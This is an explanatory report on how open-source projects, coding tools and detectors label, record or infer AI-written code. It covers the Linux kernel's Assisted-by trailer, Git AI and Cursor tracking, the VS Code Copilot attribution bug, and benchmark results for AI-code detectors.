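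By 22 July the participants had settled on Brauner's short trailer. Layton and Stoakes formally approved it and left how to describe the degree of use to a separate patch. Corbet sent out a version of the patch that evening, but he was still nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy. He asked for the view of the Technical Advisory Board, the group of kernel developers where the document had originated. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer had admitted to removing Assisted-by trailers when applying patches, which he thought seemed to defeat the purpose of the policy, and he asked whether the shorter trailer would be enough to stop this. Hildenbrand, Ryabitsev and Carvalho Chehab raised no objection to the patch in their early replies, but none of them answered that question.

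A maintainer who strips the trailer while applying a patch has already seen it, so it may have served its purpose in the review. But nobody can use it later to trace a bug or a copyright problem, and a count of labelled commits will be too low by an unknown amount.

### What the kernel's policy says now

By August 2026, the short trailer was in the linux-next copy of the Linux kernel documentation's *coding assistants* file (linux-next is the tree where maintainers combine changes meant for the next release). By September, the same wording was in another public copy of the source. Contributors may still list analysis tools after "LLM". Layton asked for a fix in July after noticing that the kernel's patch-checking script rejected the new format.

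It is less clear whether the project still asks for the trailer. One version of the page on the kernel's documentation site has no section on attribution between the rules on sign-offs and the procedure for fixing bugs. The project may have moved the rule to another document or dropped it. Every version of the page bans AI sign-offs and lists the duties of the human submitter.

The shorter trailer undermines part of the case for labels. If a court ruled against one company's model, the project could list the commits labelled "LLM" but could not tell which ones involved that model. Cook's search for a specific agent's work would fail for the same reason. The argument about reviewing still holds, because Kroah-Hartman had said he didn't care what the trailer contained as long as it was there.

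Ryabitsev has tried a way to restore some detail without naming products. In one of his own projects he taught an agent to write how he had used it:

`Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`

This is close to what Hildenbrand wanted, and it takes the developer almost no effort because the agent writes the line. Ryabitsev did not ask for it to become part of the rule.

The bug-fixing procedure in the linux-next copy requires fuller disclosure. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to build a reproducer (a test that triggers it), write a fix and check that the fix works. It must then commit the result with an Assisted-by trailer and no sign-off, and never send anything itself. If it could not build or test the fix, or had no reproducer, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports. For someone deciding how closely to read a patch,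 knowing that nobody has tested it is probably more useful than knowing that an LLM helped write it.

### Conflicting conventions

The kernel's convention has spread, but so have incompatible ones. In *AI-generated contributions to Qt*, a mailing-list thread among developers of the Qt application toolkit, one participant wrote that the Linux community seemed to be setting the standard with Assisted-by, while Claude added a Co-authored-by line by default. Co-authored-by was designed for people who wrote a commit together, and GitHub displays anyone named in it as one of the commit's authors. Assisted-by doesn't have this effect, so a project that objects to treating software as an author can accept Assisted-by and refuse Co-authored-by.

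Some projects limit how contributors may credit AI tools. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to list AI as a co-author or to use an "assisted-by" or "co-developed" trailer, according to an LWN report that Pinchart quoted in the kernel debate. Pinchart took much the same view and wanted contributors to disclose AI use outside the Git history. The policy of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, treats AI tools like any other tool and does not allow credit that would suggest they own part of a contribution. Brauner, who had persuaded systemd to adopt that policy, quoted it to the list, and Carlos Maiolino found it "very reasonable". In psf/requests, the repository of the Python library Requests, contributors must remove AI co-author lines before they submit, according to a survey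 of policies by Hora and colleagues.

Kubernetes bans the trailer but still requires disclosure, because it objects to the credit and the permanent record. Banning the trailer therefore need not mean that a project wants to hide AI use. The differing rules are still awkward for contributors. A developer whose agent adds Co-authored-by automatically has to delete the line for Requests, replace it for the kernel, and for Kubernetes delete it and disclose the AI's help elsewhere.

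Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, measured how common such rules are in the files that coding agents read for instructions. Of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026, 26.3% had a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main directory. He then looked at the files that contained rules on commit messages or pull-request descriptions.

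| Where the AI credit or disclosure would go | Files that require it | Files that prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Pull-request description | 5.7% | 1.9% |

Rules for commit messages prohibit AI attribution about twice as often as they require it, while rules for pull requests require it three times as often as they prohibit it. Zarzycki found that the two kinds of rule mostly come from different projects, so the table mainly shows disagreement between projects rather than the Kubernetes approach on a larger scale. Roughly nine in ten files with commit-message rules neither require AI attribution nor prohibit it. The percentages are rough because an AI model classified the files and Zarzycki did not correct for its errors.

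The lack of a common format makes labels harder to use outside the project that set the rule. Zarzycki notes that projects using AI to the same extent may leave different records because their attribution rules differ. A company could not search for one trailer to find out which open-source components in its product contained AI-written code.

### A legal duty to disclose

Under US Copyright Office guidance issued in March 2023, anyone who applies to register a work must already disclose AI-generated material in it and briefly explain what the human author contributed. US copyright protects only human authorship, so the Office will not register material whose expression a machine determined. Applicants must therefore exclude AI-generated content from their claim, and they may not name the AI as an author or co-author. The Office's January 2025 report on AI and copyrightability left the disclosure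 requirement in place.

The guidance has no separate rule for computer programs, which the Office registers as literary works. A company registering a program must therefore exclude AI-generated code from its claim, but it can claim the code its developers wrote and any of their changes to AI-generated code that are creative enough to qualify on their own. The duty to exclude AI-generated content applies only when there is more than a *de minimis* (trivial) amount of it, so it probably doesn't cover a completed variable name or a routine line. Like many open-source thresholds, this one isn't set as a number of lines.

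This duty also depends on the applicant's honesty. For a long program, the applicant normally deposits only about 50 pages of source code, so the Office could not check the statement against the whole program even if it had a reliable way to recognise AI-written code. Unlike a request, though, the duty has legal consequences for applicants who break it. The Office can cancel a registration if the applicant left out required information, a court can disregard a registration that relies on a knowingly false statement, and lying about a material fact in an application is an offence punishable by a fine. The duty applies only to people who choose to register, but a company that plans to register has a reason to label AI-written code from the start, because it would struggle to reconstruct the labels years later.

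### Labels that nobody can check

Ts'o's objection at the summit applies to every declared label. A contributor who wants to hide AI use can leave the label out, and nothing in the commit will reveal it. Supporters reply that kernel maintainers already depend on statements they can't check. A maintainer who receives a sign-off can't confirm that the contributor wrote the code or had their employer's permission to submit it. Ts'o himself made this point about copyright earlier in the session, saying that developers could always have submitted patches they had no right to, and that the problem had almost never come up. A sign-off still establishes who is responsible for the change. Kroah-Hartman applies the same reasoning to labels. If he suspects that a contributor has left one out, he can ask them, and if they lie, "that's on them".

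The comparison holds for responsibility but is weaker for identification. Every kernel patch must have a sign-off, so a maintainer notices when one is missing and can refuse the patch. Only AI-assisted patches are supposed to have an Assisted-by trailer, so a missing one is ambiguous. A project could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring contributors to say on every contribution whether they used AI. PicoClaw does this with its three levels, although its lowest level also covers some AI assistance. Contributors who wanted to hide their AI use would then have to make a false statement, which would be easier to hold against them than an omission.

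Responsibility also doesn't depend on the label, since the kernel's sign-off makes submitters answerable for the whole patch whether or not they mention AI. One participant in the Qt thread feared that labels would weaken responsibility by giving developers an excuse for not fully understanding the code they submit. The kernel's document guards against this by pairing the label with the submitter's duty to review everything. systemd does so without a label, by warning that contributors who can't show that they understand their code may be excluded from the project.

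Sign-offs may not protect much against copyright problems either. When Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could know whether AI-generated code met the Linux Foundation's guidance on copyright, Levin answered that the sign-off was for this. Corbet accepts the logic in his article but points out that contributors are unlikely to be better placed than maintainers to judge where a model's output came from. A contributor can honestly certify code they typed themselves, or code that a colleague passed to them with a sign-off, but has no comparable knowledge of a model's training data. Here the sign-off determines who takes the blame but does little to prevent the mistake, and the project would need the labels to find the affected code.

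## The case for having coding tools record AI use automatically

A coding tool has the exact text of each line it generates when it writes that line to a file. If it makes a record then, nobody has to remember weeks later which parts came from AI, admit to using it, or guess from the style of the code. The record can also be more detailed than a declared label. *AI Code Tracking API* documents a reporting service from Cursor, which makes an AI-based code editor. Its sample commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 came from completions, 40 from an agent and 30 from neither. This is the same mix as in the earlier example, where the change's status depended on the definition. A company that stores these three counts can apply any of those definitions, and can later switch to another without asking the developer.

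Records that name the model would also let a project find the lines affected by a court ruling against that model, which the Linux kernel's short trailer no longer allows. The name wouldn't have to appear in commit messages. A company like Amazon could use complete records to compare incident rates with and without AI.

### Three designs

When one of Cursor's AI features produces a line, Cursor stores a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text. When the developer commits, Cursor checks the committed lines against the stored fingerprints. It then reports totals for each commit: lines from Tab (completions the developer accepted), lines from Composer (agent edits the developer accepted), and non-AI lines. Cursor gets the last figure by subtracting the AI lines from the total, so "non-AI" only means that Cursor has no record of producing the line. If matches must be exact, an AI-written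 line that someone has since reformatted would count as non-AI. A common line that the developer typed could also count as AI-written if it matches one the AI wrote elsewhere.

A second product, Cursor Blame, extends `git blame`, the Git command that lists which commit last changed each line of a file. It labels each line as Tab, Agent or Human, and for Agent lines it also shows the model and a summary of the conversation that produced them. Both products require the company's Enterprise plan.

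Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records AI use while the developer works. According to Git AI's own account, the project began when its founder tried to measure how much of their own code AI had written. The dashboards in Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines that each tool had inserted, but the totals never came close to the number of added lines that GitHub showed for the founder.

Git AI therefore installs hooks, which are small commands that run automatically at fixed points, in each coding agent it supports. Just before the agent edits a file, one hook takes a snapshot, and Git AI credits any changes since the previous snapshot to the human. Just after the edit, a second hook takes another snapshot, and Git AI credits the difference to the agent. The snapshots stay on the developer's computer. When the developer commits, Git AI condenses them into a log of the line ranges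 written in each agent session, with the agent, the model and a link to the session. It attaches the log to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores separately, so adding it doesn't alter the commit or its message.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed file format that any tool could use. Version 0.1.0, published in January, links ranges of lines to a conversation and, optionally, to a model. Each range can be labelled human, AI, mixed or unknown, so a tool can record that the origin of some code is unclear, which Cursor's own commit counts don't allow. To look up a line, a program runs `git blame` to find the commit that last touched it, opens the trace for that commit, and finds the range that contains the line. A range may also include a fingerprint of its text, so a program can recognise the code after someone moves it.

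The format leaves many decisions to implementers, including where to store the traces and what to do with them when a developer rewrites the Git history. Few fields are required, so a record that attributes lines 1 to 50 of a file to AI is valid even if it names neither the model nor the commit. Without the commit, a reviewer can't tell which version of the file the line numbers refer to. The draft also contains inconsistencies, such as a rule for the version field that would reject "0.1.0", the number in its own examples.

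### One change in Git AI

Suppose a developer has a 20-line file, adds a two-line comment at the end describing a function that calculates discounts, and asks an agent to write the function. The hook that runs before the edit takes a snapshot, so Git AI credits the comment to the developer. The agent then adds ten lines, 23 to 32, and Git AI uses a second snapshot to credit those to the agent's session. Before committing, the developer changes a number on line 30, and Git AI credits that line to the developer. The note on the commit lists the other nine lines as the agent's.

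The next day the developer rewrites line 25 and makes a second commit. The first note doesn't change. When someone runs `git-ai blame`, Git AI's version of `git blame`, it finds that the second commit was the last to change line 25. The log for that commit has no entry attributing the line to an agent, so the command shows the developer's name.

Meanwhile, a colleague has added five lines at the top of the file. The developer rebases, which replays the two commits on top of the colleague's version and produces new commits with new identifiers. The existing notes stay attached to the old commits. Git AI goes through the new commits in order, finds where the agent's lines now are, and writes new notes. The developer then merges the two commits by squashing them into one, and Git AI combines the two logs into a single note.

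| Stage | Lines credited to the agent | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | 23–32 | 10 |
| First commit, after the edit to line 30 | 23–29, 31–32 | 9 |
| Second commit, after the edit to line 25 | 23–24, 26–29, 31–32 | 8 |
| Rebase, which moves everything down five lines | 28–29, 31–34, 36–37 | 8 |
| Squash merge | 28–29, 31–34, 36–37 | 8 |

The agent wrote eight of the 12 lines added in the merged commit, or 67%, compared with 75% of those in the first commit and none in the second. Squashing the commits could have removed a trailer on the first one, but the note preserves the attribution.

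### When an edited line becomes human again

In this example, the developer took over authorship of line 30 by changing one number. Git AI may treat such lines less strictly in its summaries, because the sample on the project's introductory page, *git-ai*, divides a commit into 6% "you", 2% "mixed" and 92% "ai".

*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that attributes edited code to the agent or the developer based on how much the text has changed. For each changed block, the tool compares the old and new versions using a BLEU score, a measure of overlap devised for machine translation. A score of 1 means that the versions match, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. If the score is above 0.75, a threshold that users can adjust, the code is still attributed to the agent. Otherwise, it is attributed to the developer. The method is meant to preserve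 the agent's attribution after formatting or renaming and remove it after a rewrite of the logic.

In its usual form, BLEU takes the fraction of tokens (words, numbers and symbols) in the new version that also occur in the old one. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four tokens, and then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty if the new version is shorter:

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

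If a developer changes 50 to 40 in the nine-token line `if quantity > 50: return price * 0.9`, the four fractions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6. The score is 0.60, so the line counts as human-written. If the same edit falls in the middle of a 40-token block, the fractions are 39/40, 37/39, 35/38 and 33/37. The score is 0.93, so the whole block still counts as the agent's. Tracybot may split code into tokens differently, but the length of the block would still affect the result. The score also ignores meaning. Replacing ">" with "<" in the longer block would reverse who gets the discount, but the score would still be 0.93.

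Albu and colleagues showed 24 people screenshots of five cases. In four of the cases, more than 83% of participants agreed with Tracybot's attribution. The researchers take this as support for the threshold, but the support is weak because agreement with one setting doesn't show that another would have done worse. Nobody in the survey used the tool, and 19 of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience. Some participants thought a choice between human and agent was too simple for code a developer had modified, and asked for a layered view of authorship.

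The right threshold depends on what the record is for. A team that sends agent-written code to a senior reviewer would want a low threshold, because a high one lets developers avoid review by making light edits. A team that mainly wants to give developers credit for their work would prefer a high one.

Tracybot also helps show how much the person directed the work, which line counts don't measure. It groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it, and shows the full conversation next to the lines that conversation produced. A reviewer can then see whether the developer wrote a detailed specification or typed "go ahead".

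### Copilot's false credits in VS Code

In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, gained a setting that adds a Co-authored-by trailer to commits with AI-generated code. The trailer names Copilot, the AI assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The setting was off by default, and GitHub (2026) listed it among the small improvements in version 1.110. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git*, product manager Courtney Webster then proposed changing the default to "all", which adds the trailer after any use of AI, even an inline completion. Dmitriy Vasyura, a member of the VS Code team, merged the proposal on 16 April without a release note.

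Developers soon found Copilot credited in commits they had written without it, in some cases with the editor's AI features switched off. VS Code added the trailer after they had finalised the commit message, so they couldn't see it before committing. One developer threw away a message Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one, and still found the trailer in the log.

Vasyura apologised and explained that some customers expected this kind of attribution. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* quotes Vasyura as admitting that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". In version 1.119, dated 6 May (Visual Studio Code, 2026), Microsoft turned the default off again and fixed the faulty detection.

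The faulty detection shows that a record can be wrong even when a tool makes it automatically. While it lasted, a company that relied on Copilot trailers to assign extra review could have sent human-written changes to the wrong queue. Individual developers were also at risk. One, quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, feared appearing to have used an AI that their company had not approved. Estimates of the AI share based on Copilot trailers may be unreliable for commits from late April and early May 2026.

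The setting would have caused confusion even without the bug. Besides "off" and "all", it has the value "chatAndAgent", which leaves out completions. heise online's *WTF* found that this was the default in a brief test of version 1.118, although the proposal had set it to "all". Microsoft may have narrowed the default before dropping it. Each value in effect defines an AI-written commit differently, but the trailer looks the same under all of them.

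### What the records miss

Most errors in a tool record make AI-written code look human. If a developer pastes in a chatbot's answer from a browser, or uses an agent that Git AI doesn't support, the file changes between two snapshots and Git AI attributes the change to the developer. Cursor counts the same lines as non-AI. Tracybot doesn't try to detect AI-written code from outside the agents it supports. If a developer types a change that an AI suggested, as the engineer at Amazon may have done, all three tools record it as human work.

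Automatic records can also attribute a person's work to an agent. Git AI takes snapshots before and after an agent's edit and credits the agent with everything that changed between them. If the developer saves their own work in that interval, the log would probably attribute it to the agent. If an agent reformats a file that a person wrote, the log could also credit the agent with logic it didn't write.

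A vendor's tracking can also miss the output of its own tool. In a Cursor forum post, *Add background agent commits to AI code tracking API*, a customer who wanted to label pull requests with the share of code written by AI complained that the data left out commits by Cursor's background agents. The customer had also seen lines that Cursor wrote counted as zero, and got different results when committing inside Cursor than outside it. The service now lists "cloud" as a possible source of a commit, so Cursor may have since added the background agents' commits.

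Many records are never created because a setting is off. Cursor Blame does nothing until a team administrator enables it, and VS Code users have had to turn on attribution themselves since version 1.119. A company can avoid this problem by installing Git AI on every employee's computer, as the tool's makers encourage, but an open-source maintainer can't install it on volunteers' computers.

Records can also get lost on the way to the reviewer. Git AI lists some Git operations that it does not fully handle, including `git mv`, which renames a file, and `filter-branch`, which rewrites a project's history in bulk. If a maintainer squashes a pull request on GitHub's website, the merge runs on GitHub's servers, where the program on the developer's computer can't update the notes, so someone has to set up separate handling for those merges. Notes may also collide when hundreds of developers write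 them to the same repository, and Git AI recommends its own hosted storage for teams of that size.

Notes may also fail to reach open-source projects, because outside contributors usually work in their own copies of the repository. Merging a pull request brings in their commits but not their notes, unless the maintainer fetches those separately. Patches sent by email, as in Linux kernel development, normally omit the notes too. Even when the notes arrive, reviewers may not see them. When Git AI reached version 1.0, its founder asked employees of GitHub and similar platforms to help display AI-written lines on the page where reviewers read a change.

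Finally, developers can alter the record. A Git note is plain text, and anyone with write access to the repository can edit or delete it with one command. The commit keeps the same identifier, so nothing in the commit reveals the edit. Developers can also delete the snapshots on their own computer before they commit. This is a serious weakness under a ban or a rule that requires senior review, because developers with a reason to falsify the record also control it. It hardly matters in a team that keeps records to save its members labelling work.

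### Signed records and agent accounts

A cryptographic signature can prevent this kind of tampering, provided that the developer doesn't hold the key. If an agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor can sign a statement that the agent wrote certain lines of a commit. Anyone can check the signature, and it becomes invalid if the developer changes the statement. Some build services already sign similar statements about which source code a compiled program came from. A signature made on the developer's own computer is much weaker evidence, because the developer could use the same key to sign a different statement.

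A signature can't establish that a record is complete. A developer can discard the signed statement and commit the agent's code as their own. A vendor can vouch for what its model produced, but nobody can vouch that no AI was involved, since no tool can observe everything the developer read or copied. A company could refuse any commit without a signed record, which would make a missing record as noticeable as a missing sign-off, but a developer could still retype code from a second screen. A signature also doesn't show that a record is accurate. If Microsoft had signed the trailers in April, the incorrect credits to Copilot would have looked more trustworthy.

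Separate accounts for agents are simpler. The agent uploads its commits through its own account on the hosting platform, and the platform's log shows which account they came from. This is better evidence than the author name in Git, which is unverified. A separate account also lets a company restrict what the agent may do, whatever rule the company applies to the code.

Although a commit from an agent's account almost certainly involved the agent, a commit from a person's account may also have involved one. Agents that run on a developer's computer normally use the developer's own account, and a developer can copy an agent's work from its branch and upload it under their own name. The account also doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the agent. An agent account would be a useful warning sign for projects such as Zed, which object only to unsupervised agents, but someone who wants to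 get around the rule can give their agent an ordinary-looking account.

Both measures are most useful where one organisation controls the computers, the coding tools and the repository. A company could require its agents to run on servers it manages, under their own accounts, and block other AI tools on its network. It would then have fairly complete records of honest work, and a careless developer would be unlikely to leave a gap in them.

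### Who controls the data

Outside such a company, the records depend partly on the firms that sell the agents. Git AI announces in a banner on its home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, that the project is now part of OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. According to a headline in Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a news listing dated 13 September, OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to help Codex "prove its ROI" (return on investment). The copyright notice on the home page still names a company called Next Element. OpenAI clearly has the founders and the project, but it is uncertain whether it bought the company.

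Customers use Git AI to compare agents, for example by how much of each agent's code survives review, and OpenAI, which makes one of those agents, now runs the tool. The open-source code offers some protection, since anyone can inspect how the tool counts or continue the project independently. The notes also sit in the customer's own repository, in a format that other programs can read. Cursor's customers depend more on their vendor, because Cursor Blame fetches its attribution data from Cursor's servers. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Pierre, a code storage company. OpenAI could then supply the agent, the record of what the agent wrote, and the storage for both the code and the record.

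An employer can use the same data to monitor individual developers. Cursor's reporting service attaches the developer's email address to each commit's line counts, and a manager can request the figures for a single person. A sample dashboard on Git AI's home page lists pull requests with their author, AI share, model and cost. Some participants in the Tracybot survey warned that companies could misuse such records to monitor developers.

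Stored conversations are more sensitive than line counts, because a developer may have pasted a password into a prompt or asked something they would not have asked a colleague. Cursor Blame shows only a summary, and Git AI keeps the conversations out of the repository and stores a link. Tracybot displays them in full to anyone who pulls the branch, and Albu and colleagues leave access rules to future work. To decide whether a change needs another reviewer, a company only needs to know the change's AI share before the merge, so it could keep the prompts and personal totals away from managers.

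Monitoring can also make the records less accurate. If managers reward a high share of AI-written code, a developer can raise it by having an agent rewrite working code. A developer whose managers distrust AI can paste in code from a chatbot in a browser, and the coding tool will record it as human work.

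## The case for inferring AI authorship from the code itself

A detector works from the code alone, so it can check lines that the contributor did not label and the coding tool did not record, such as a chatbot's answer pasted from a browser.

A company can also run a detector on code that already exists. Labels and tool records cover only changes made after someone set them up, and a company can't add them later to open-source components that other people wrote. Scanning also takes little computing time. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that their most accurate detector processed 500,000 pieces of code in just over four hours on two graphics processors.

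Detectors could also help projects check declared labels. In the Linux kernel, where a missing Assisted-by trailer is ambiguous, a detector could flag the unlabelled patches that look most AI-written, and a maintainer could ask the contributors about them. A wrong flag would then lead only to one question and an answer, and contributors would have more reason to be honest if they knew someone might check.

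Even a detector that often misjudges individual changes can give a good estimate of the AI share, as long as its error rates are known. The estimate is:

AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The detector in the earlier example flagged 125 of 1,000 commits, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The formula gives (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%, which is correct. A company can measure the false positive rate on its own code from before AI coding tools existed, since every flag there is a mistake. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on which models the developers use and how much they edit the output. If either rate differs from its measured value on the code being checked, the estimate will be wrong.

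### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure features of the code's style and structure, such as the share of lines that are comments, the length of names, or how deeply instructions are nested. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which values are typical of AI. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, started with about 30 features and kept two: the share of lines that are comments, and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. They added fixed rules, including one that flags code if more than 30% of its lines read like ordinary prose. On the training data, this rule caught about a tenth of the AI-written examples but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the human-written ones.

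A contributor who disputes such a flag can at least see the reason for it. But some of the signals are unlikely to survive in a real project. For example, another of the team's rules looks for a line containing only the name of the programming language, such as "python", which is left over from how chatbots format their answers. A developer would normally delete that line before committing, because most programs would not run with it.

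Other detectors measure how predictable the code is to a language model. At each point in the code, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that follows had probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Suppose the model assigned the variable name `quantity` a probability of 1/4, which gives two bits, and `qleft` a probability of 1/64, which gives six. An AI would be more likely to write `quantity`, and a person in a hurry might write `qleft`. The detector averages the surprise over the whole file and flags files with a low average.

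*CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes several refinements of this idea. DetectGPT compares a text's score with the scores of slightly altered copies, and Binoculars compares the scores two different models give the same text. These methods need no labelled training examples, so they can't pick up the quirks of a particular training set.

The third approach is to take a model already trained on large amounts of code and fine-tune it on examples labelled "human" or "AI" so that it can classify new ones. GPTSniffer does this with CodeBERT, and CoDet-M4 with UniXcoder. Berdichevsky and colleagues instead put the code into a prompt for a general language model, ask whether a machine generated it, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the answers "0" and "1". Fine-tuned detectors can use patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it is hard to tell what those patterns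 are.

### Why code is harder than prose

Programmers have fewer ways to express an idea than prose writers do. In the Python line `for i in range(n):`, the developer could have chosen names other than `i` and `n`, but the language requires the closing bracket and the colon. Those tokens are almost entirely predictable whether a person or an AI wrote them, so they give a detector almost no evidence of authorship.

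Projects deliberately remove more of the choices. Many run a formatter, a program that rewrites spacing, line breaks and sometimes quotation marks in a uniform style. Style guides set naming rules, and AI models tend to match the style of the file they are editing. A detector designed for prose may depend on the habits that these conventions suppress.

Short changes make the problem worse. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a two-line function, written by a person, that sorts a list and returns part of it. The paper's detector flagged it as AI-written, apparently because it was concise and had no comments. The detector also classified a heavily commented function by GPT-4 as human-written. Probably no detector could be sure about either one. Most research avoids the shortest cases, and two of the benchmarks below leave out anything under six lines, which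 would exclude many bug fixes.

### Four recent benchmarks

*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing detectors, with 1.06 million code samples in seven languages and AI-written code from 43 models. The earlier CoDet-M4 dataset had about 500,000 samples in three languages, with AI-written code from five models. Droid's samples include solutions to programming-competition problems, general software from GitHub, and code that accompanies research papers. The researchers also used the collection to train their own detectors, called DroidDetect.

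CodeMirage is smaller, with about 210,000 files in ten languages, but its human-written files are more certain to be genuine because they come from a collection made in May 2022, before AI coding tools were in wide use. Guo and colleagues had ten commercial-grade models summarise each file and write a new one from the summary. They rejected any result too close to the original, then had the models disguise the code they had generated.

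*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) extended Droid to about 2 million samples, 77 models and nine languages. In *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, a competition run through the Association for Computational Linguistics, 81 teams entered the main contest, which was to separate human-written from AI-written code. The 500,000 training samples were all programming-competition solutions in Python, Java or C++, and 91% were in Python. The equally large test set added five more languages, as well as research and production code. AICD Bench and Task 13 share some researchers and both build on the Droid data, so a flaw in that data could affect three of the four benchmarks.

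Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the earlier example has an F1 score of 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71 on AI-written code. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for AI-written and human-written code. The same detector scores 0.96 on human-written code, so its macro-F1 is 0.84. Droid instead uses a weighted average, in which the more common class counts for more.

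### New languages and new kinds of code

Detectors can be almost perfect on code like their training data. The larger DroidDetect model averages a weighted F1 of 0.99 across the seven languages when trained on all of them. Orel and colleagues trained the smaller DroidDetect model on one kind of code at a time to test how much this depended on the training data. The version trained on general software scored 0.99 on general software, 0.76 on research code and 0.54 on competition solutions. Detectors trained on a single language scored higher on similar languages. One trained on C and C++ scored 0.97 on C#, but only 0.74 on Python and 0.67 on Go.

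AICD Bench separates the two effects. Its detectors were trained on competition solutions in three languages. The table gives their average macro-F1 on four kinds of test code.

| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same kind of code, same languages | 0.63 |
| Same kind of code, new languages | 0.42 |
| New kind of code, same languages | 0.20 |
| New kind of code, new languages | 0.21 |

These averages somewhat understate what detectors can do, because they include some very weak ones and the researchers were not trying to build the best one possible. Still, random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test, and no detector they trained beat it. Six detectors all scored 0.18, which is what a program would get by always giving the less common answer on a test where that answer is right 22% of the time. These detectors probably labelled everything as AI. The researchers' review of errors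 fits this explanation, because every detector misjudged some of the same human-written samples, but they did not all misjudge any one AI-written sample. Oddly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model with no training for the task, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample when it reasoned step by step.

The competition produced the same pattern, with some exceptions. In this table "familiar" means the validation set, which resembles the training data.

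| Detector | Familiar code | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned, official entry (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.989 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Classifier on GraphCodeBERT (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.982 | 0.251 (on 1,000 samples) |
| Classifier on three style features (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.648 | 0.639 |

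The first column alone gives a buyer no way to choose between the top four. Berdichevsky and colleagues got their best results by training less. They used a single pass through the data, made small adjustments, and removed most of the Python examples so that the detector wouldn't specialise in Python. The style features lost little accuracy on the test set, but they were not very accurate to begin with.

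Several detectors failed by flagging too much code. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.88 on unfamiliar code but a precision of 0.22, so almost four in five of the detector's flags were wrong. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) raised their score from 0.48 to 0.70 just by flagging code only when the detector was completely confident, and finished tenth. A company could also raise its detector's confidence threshold, but it would need labelled examples of its own code to know where to set it.

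Supporters of detectors can reasonably respond that training on broader data would improve these results. In the Droid experiments, the original CoDet-M4 detector averaged 0.48 across languages. After Orel and colleagues retrained the same underlying model on their collection, it scored 0.99. A company knows which languages it uses and has plenty of old code to serve as human-written examples. It could generate AI-written examples with the tools its developers use, which would avoid most of the shift from competition problems to production software. Tests on real commits can show whether such a detector would also work on small edits to existing files.

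### New models

A detector trained this way must also work on code from models released later. Guo and colleagues tested this by training detectors on code from one model and testing them on code from the other nine. Fine-tuned detectors were the most accurate overall but lost more accuracy than the others when the model changed. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the detectors had learned peculiarities of one model's code. The best of them still performed reasonably well. *AICD Bench*, by Orel and colleagues, reports that fine-tuned detectors such as one based on CodeT5+ exceeded an F1 of 0.80 on unseen models in CodeMirage.

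Working out which model wrote the code is much harder. AICD Bench tests whether detectors can attribute code to one of 11 model families or to a human. The average macro-F1 was 0.15 for models that the detectors had trained on and 0.05 for new models from the same families. The best detector scored 0.33 overall. It recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI's models but only 7% of the code from DeepSeek's. If a project labelled code only as "LLM" and later needed to find one model's code after a court ruling, it couldn't rely on these detectors.

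The benchmarks are also out of date. The OpenAI samples in AICD Bench come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and none of its 11 model families is Anthropic's, although Claude Code is one of the most widely used coding agents. CodeMirage includes one Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about code from the models of late 2026. Code from newer models might be easier to recognise if it has a distinctive style, or harder if it better matches the surrounding code.

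### Disguised and mixed code

A contributor who wants to evade a rule can ask the AI to disguise its code. Orel and colleagues produced disguised code for Droid in two ways. They told models to write like a human, and they fine-tuned models on 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers to prefer the human style. The table shows how often each detector flagged the disguised code and how often it wrongly flagged human-written code.

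| Detector | Disguised AI code flagged | Human code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 10% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability | 48% | 16% |
| CoDet-M4, original | 63% | 62% |
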